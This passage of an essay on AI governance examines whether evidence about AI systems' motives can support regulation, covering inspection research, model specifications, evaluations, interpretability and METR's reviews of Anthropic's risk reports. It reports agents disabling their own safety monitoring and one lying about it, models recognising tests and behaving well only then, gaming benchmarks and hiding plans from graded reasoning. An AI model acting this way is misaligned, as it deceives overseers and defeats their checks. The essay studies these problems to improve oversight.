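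### Do firms resent inspectors?

A company's employees can feel distrusted, even though the company itself can't. An engineer who cares about safety might do only what is required once her employer has turned everything into a checklist. The effect should be weaker when a law applies to every company in an industry, because it singles nobody out. Competition also matters more to companies than it did to the agents in the experiment, who had no rivals. In *Trust or Check?*, a developer who pays for safety out of conscience when nobody is checking earns 0.4 a round less than its unsafe competitors, and other developers copy those competitors. Inspections that catch the unsafe competitors help such a developer.

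Studies of real organisations mostly find that enforcement improves compliance. *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance* reports a Norwegian experiment that divided municipal home-care services into three groups. One group had an inspection, one attended guidance workshops and one had neither. Inspectors visited all of them 24 to 30 months later. Compliance was better in the group that had already been inspected, but the workshops had made no significant difference. If the first inspection reduced goodwill, the loss was too small to cancel its benefit.

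In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed research on environmental rules and found that monitoring and enforcement significantly reduced emissions as well as violations. The fall in emissions suggests that organisations did something useful rather than merely learning to satisfy inspectors. But pollution is relatively easy to measure, and an AI company's inspectors have no equally direct measure of how much harm its systems might do.

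The evidence is less clear about whether penalties or checks matter more. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied pollution rules and found that one more fine raised compliance substantially more than one more inspection, and that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations that ran nursing homes. By contrast, they found partial support for the idea that executives comply more when they expect inspectors to detect violations, but none for the idea that more likely or harsher punishment affects compliance. Nursing homes faced a narrow range of punishments, which may have made any effect of severity hard to find. Large AI companies have lawyers and accountants to work out what a fine would cost, so they probably resemble industrial polluters more than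 nursing homes.

The nursing homes also provide the best evidence that trust can help with organisations. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), which uses data from Australian inspections in 1987, Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after visits in which managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspectors were more distrustful of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so they may have trusted managers who were already likely to improve, which could explain some of the improvement.

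Braithwaite and Makkai recommend that regulators begin with dialogue and trust, and become more punitive if someone abuses that trust. Such a regulator would behave rather like the users in the model who check less after a few good rounds, and well-meaning managers would have less reason to feel insulted. The strategy suits a nursing home that keeps poor records, because an inspector can discover the problem and return with a fine. It is riskier with an AI system that could do irreversible harm the first time it fails, because the regulator would learn that the company had abused its trust only after the harm was done.

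## Can evidence about an AI system's motives support its governance?

A regulator who can't wait for the first failure needs to know beforehand how a system is disposed to behave. The motivation-attributing and commitment accounts seem to offer this knowledge. A patient who knows that his doctor cares about him, or takes her duties seriously, can expect good treatment even when nobody is checking. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have motives at all, but something less than human motives might be enough for regulators if outsiders could find evidence of it.

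### Competence and alignment

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, propose "alignment" as a substitute. They work for Google, which sells AI assistants, and they have in mind assistants that plan and carry out a series of actions, such as organising a birthday party, without the user specifying each one. On their account, trust in an assistant is well placed when four conditions hold:

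- The assistant can do what it is supposed to do.
- The assistant is aligned with the user's values and interests.
- The developer is competent to build a capable assistant.
- The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

Manzini and colleagues mention motives and commitments only in their condition about the developer's alignment. They agree with Ryan that AI systems have neither, and so cannot truly betray anyone. They instead require the assistant's aims to fit the user's. They imagine someone who thinks his assistant books holidays to suit him, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for preferential treatment. The assistant works as intended, but his trust is misplaced. He would struggle to discover this from the assistant's record, because he never sees the better holidays it passed over.

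On one account, the word "trust" fits AI systems because people can't be certain what such systems will do. Uncertainty isn't enough for trust, since a gambler is uncertain about a roulette wheel without trusting it. The account is stronger where it includes the developer, whom users can appropriately blame.

Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three sources. Developers should test an assistant's design, including its effects on users, and keep monitoring it after release. Companies should publish their principles, have teams independent of the builders test the models, and make claims precise enough for others to prove false. Outside bodies should check that companies do these things, because a company can improve its reputation by signing a commitment and lose little by ignoring it.

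Much of this evidence concerns the company, so it suits Hawley's account better than Baier's. It also doesn't settle whose interests count, as Manzini and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model perfectly aligned with the hospital that bought it could still have harmed the man on dialysis.

### Good conduct without good motives

Some of the same researchers later made a proposal that depends even less on what is in a system's mind. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that gather, judge and spread knowledge, such as automated scientists or journalists. They propose that such an agent should demonstrate competence in its field, be falsifiable and behave virtuously. Falsifiability means that the agent gives an auditable justification for its conclusion and states the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer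 hold, much as Lumbroso recommends for coding agents. Virtuous behaviour includes telling the truth, admitting ignorance and revising beliefs when new evidence appears. They argue that agents that reliably do these things serve the same purpose as an honest human expert, "regardless of their internal states".

It is far easier for an inspector to count how often a system admits that it doesn't know something than to find out whether it is humble. The proposal also avoids the dispute about consciousness that made Ryan's premises hard to test.

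But Marchal and colleagues don't leave inner states aside entirely. They complain that today's agents are not truth-seeking, because their pursuit of accuracy is "largely instrumental". A model may check that a citation exists, for example, only because its training rewarded it for meeting factual standards. If only conduct mattered, its reason for checking would be irrelevant. As with the frightened doctor, the reason matters because an agent that checks citations only for a reward may stop when the reward no longer depends on checking.

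### Writing values down and training them in

Developers now try to give their models good dispositions by writing down how the models should behave and training them accordingly. Typically, people or other AI models grade a model's answers against written criteria, and training makes the kinds of answers that get high grades more likely.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Baier gave the same reason for wanting goodwill in people who have discretion. However, OpenAI's version of care is mostly about conduct. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),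 it means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following professional norms and doing work people can rely on.

The new Spec also addresses the problem raised by Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple out of kindness. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should leave the decision to him.

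Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets rules of action. He thinks the contrast has probably widened. OpenAI removed sections telling its models to love humanity and be curious, which it described as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Anthropic's document is closer to Baier, who looks for a good motive behind good conduct, and OpenAI's is closer to Hawley, who asks what the trustee ought to do.

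An inspector can't rely on a description of a model's character, because the description is not evidence that the model has that character. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters.

### Does a trained disposition count as a commitment?

If training succeeds in making a model reliably tell users when it has made a mistake, this behavior could be a commitment even though the developer instilled it, since parents and teachers instill many of our commitments too.

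A better objection is that a disposition alone is not a commitment in Hawley's sense. A friend who promised to help you move house still owes you the help if she loses interest. But if a developer retrains the model and it stops admitting mistakes, the model has broken no promise, and the old disposition does not bind the new version. The developer may have made a commitment by leading people to expect candour, although it promises rather little by publishing a document about how it *wants* its models to behave. It would commit itself to much more by stating which parts of the document a particular model meets, and how often.

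Bennett's psychological commitments, which can fade without anyone breaking a promise, are a closer match. A trained disposition might qualify as one if it guided the model's choices in unfamiliar situations and held up under pressure. But training that rewards candid answers can produce at least two dispositions, one to be candid and one to give whatever answers the graders like, and these look the same as long as the graders like candour.

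The Spec also raises a problem about who can release a model from its duties. OpenAI classed the principle that models should control and communicate side effects as "user-level", which means users can explicitly override it. A user can decline to hear about side effects, just as a person can normally waive a promise made to them. But side effects often fall on other people, and a programmer who waives the rule for her coding agent can't waive it on behalf of the customers whose data the agent might expose.

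### How a system behaves under test

To find out which disposition a model has, testers can give it an opportunity to misbehave. They might leave a password where a coding agent will find it and see whether the agent uses it to open files they told it to leave alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, classifies incidents in a similar way. Its June progress report (METR, 2026) charts them by how deceptive the agent was and how far it *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended. Saying that an agent acted knowingly is a claim about its state of mind, but records can support it, for instance by showing that the agent had just read the rule it broke.

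Even a well-documented incident can have more than one explanation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin about a letter from Anthropic to Congress. The letter described incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

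The two explanations call for different remedies. Engineers can correct a bad setting in an afternoon, while bad goals might require retraining the model or withdrawing it. A company has an interest in the explanation that costs less to fix, so somebody else should examine the evidence. OpenAI's new Spec is unhelpful because it replaces separate categories for misaligned goals and execution errors with a single category for failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the two categories separate, and regulators should also distinguish between them.

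Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of an AI system's motives. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a harmful aim, and the tests would expose such an agent 90% of the time. If harmless agents always pass, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. Now suppose a harmful agent would recognise the tests 80% of the time and behave well whenever it did. The tests would then expose only 18% of harmful agents (90% of the 20% that did not recognise them), and a pass would reduce the chance only to about 8%.

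Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This rule would help if models obeyed it, but whether they do is one of the things the tests are meant to determine.

### What a model writes about itself

Asking people about their motives often works, though imperfectly. It works less well with a language model, because training directly shapes how the model describes itself. A developer who rewards a model for describing itself as honest will get that description whether or not the model is honest. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

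Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Marchal and colleagues cite findings that this reasoning can be a plausible story about an output the model would have produced anyway. So it may not be better evidence of the model's motives than the answer, even though it might include a plan that the answer would leave out.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. If graders see a model's reasoning and mark it down for containing a bad plan, the model may learn to stop making such plans, or it may learn only to stop writing them down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anyone who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know what its graders could see.

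An agent's admission is more useful than a denial. If an agent reports that it switched off a safety check, investigators know where to look in the logs and can confirm the report without trusting the agent.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to read a neural network's internal states, which could avoid some of the problems with using behaviour and self-description as evidence. Marchal and colleagues describe two techniques. In *causal tracing*, researchers alter an internal representation while the network is working and see whether its conclusion changes. If it does, that representation helped to produce the conclusion. *Influence functions* estimate which parts of the training data contributed most to a particular piece of reasoning.

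Causal tracing could help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. They could suppress the pattern, run the same tests again and compare the results. If an agent that had left the password alone now used it, its earlier restraint would look like a response to being tested. This comparison would be more informative than running many more ordinary tests.

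The inference depends on having identified the pattern correctly. Suppressing it might also damage something else, such as the model's general caution, and a change in behaviour would then be weaker evidence than it seemed. If the behaviour didn't change, the model might be recognising tests in some other way. There may also be no single pattern that corresponds to caring about the user. Marchal and colleagues think interpretability could one day let auditors verify how an agent weighed its evidence, but they call the field "nascent" and warn that its methods may not scale to the largest models. Interpretability also requires access to the network itself, which most companies with leading models don't give the public.

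### METR's verdict on Anthropic

A developer can combine several kinds of evidence in one argument, as Anthropic did in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour pervasively. The argument draws on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Even so, it raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

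These supports are less independent than they look. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, both the current assessment and those of earlier models could miss a hidden aim, and the company's reassuring experience with the earlier models would be weaker evidence.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that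 Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had used similar reasoning a year earlier, when its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from older Claude models was low, partly because of what they couldn't do. This is a good reason for calm, but it is almost no evidence of the models' motives, and it will soon stop applying as models become more capable.

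The circumstances of the October review also limit its value as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But everyone else may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help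 other developers move faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment about evidence the public can't see, just as buyers have to trust a certifier.

### Where a good record runs out

A record of good performance covers only situations like the ones in the record. This would limit what regulators could learn about an AI system if they ignored its motives and looked only at its performance.

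Suppose the programmer's coding agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a serious fault, and she reviewed its work each time. She now considers letting it manage her company's servers overnight, unsupervised. To apply the record to the new job, she has to assume something about why the agent did well. The record is encouraging if the agent was disposed to produce software that works. But if it was disposed to produce whatever she would approve, the record gives her little reason for confidence, because nobody will be there to approve its work overnight. She can't determine which is true by counting more successes on tasks she reviews.

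Anyone who gives an agent more responsibility because of its record is relying on a view about its dispositions, even if they haven't examined that view. An agent can have dispositions without having feelings, so a regulator can apply Jones's test to a machine by removing the threat, without settling whether the machine is conscious.

The programmer could instead refuse to extend the agent's responsibilities, or limit what it can access. That is often the right decision, and it requires no theory of motives. But people use agents largely because agents can exercise discretion, so tight limits remove much of the benefit. The limits and monitors are also software, and a capable agent may find ways around them. METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models improve. Unless safeguards improve at least as fast, the case for letting models do more will depend increasingly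 on evidence about their dispositions.

### Making a claim about motives checkable

Cotra observes that companies are "not in the business" of making structured, standardised claims about safety that others could verify or falsify. The claim "Our agent is honest" is too vague to verify. A verifiable claim would specify the agent's version, the range of situations, the rate of good behaviour and the result that would refute it.

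For instance, a company could state that its coding agent reports at least 99% of the times it switches off a safety check, whether or not it has reason to think anyone is watching. Testers could then run 2,000 tasks in which the agent switches off a check. In 1,000 of them, the instructions say that a reviewer will read the logs, and in the other 1,000 they say that logging is off. Suppose the agent fails to report the change 8 times in the first set and 60 times in the second. The gap is 5.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The company's claim would be false, and the agent's honesty would depend partly on whether its instructions said that someone would read the logs.

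Equal results on both sets would be weaker evidence in the agent's favour, because it might have recognised both as tests. Evidence about motives is therefore better at exposing a bad disposition than at establishing a good one. A regulator could reasonably refuse permission because of a large gap between the results, but should not grant an agent wide powers just because there was no gap.

Auditors can also test their own methods. Engineers could train 20 copies of a model to pursue a hidden aim, mix them with 20 ordinary copies and ask auditors who don't know which is which to sort them. If the auditors find 18 of the altered copies and wrongly flag only one ordinary copy, an audit that finds no hidden aim in a new model deserves some weight, but it deserves very little if they find only 6. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk concerns this detection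 rate. The exercise probably overstates the auditors' ability, though, since an aim that engineers planted may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

The people who write such tests should keep them from the people who train the models. Developers should disclose whether graders scored the models' reasoning, because that determines how much the reasoning can reveal. When a developer changes a model or gives it new powers, a claim about the model should lapse until someone repeats the tests.

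The company should also sign the claim, as it would sign a declaration under the AI Act, so that someone owes an explanation if the claim turns out to be false.
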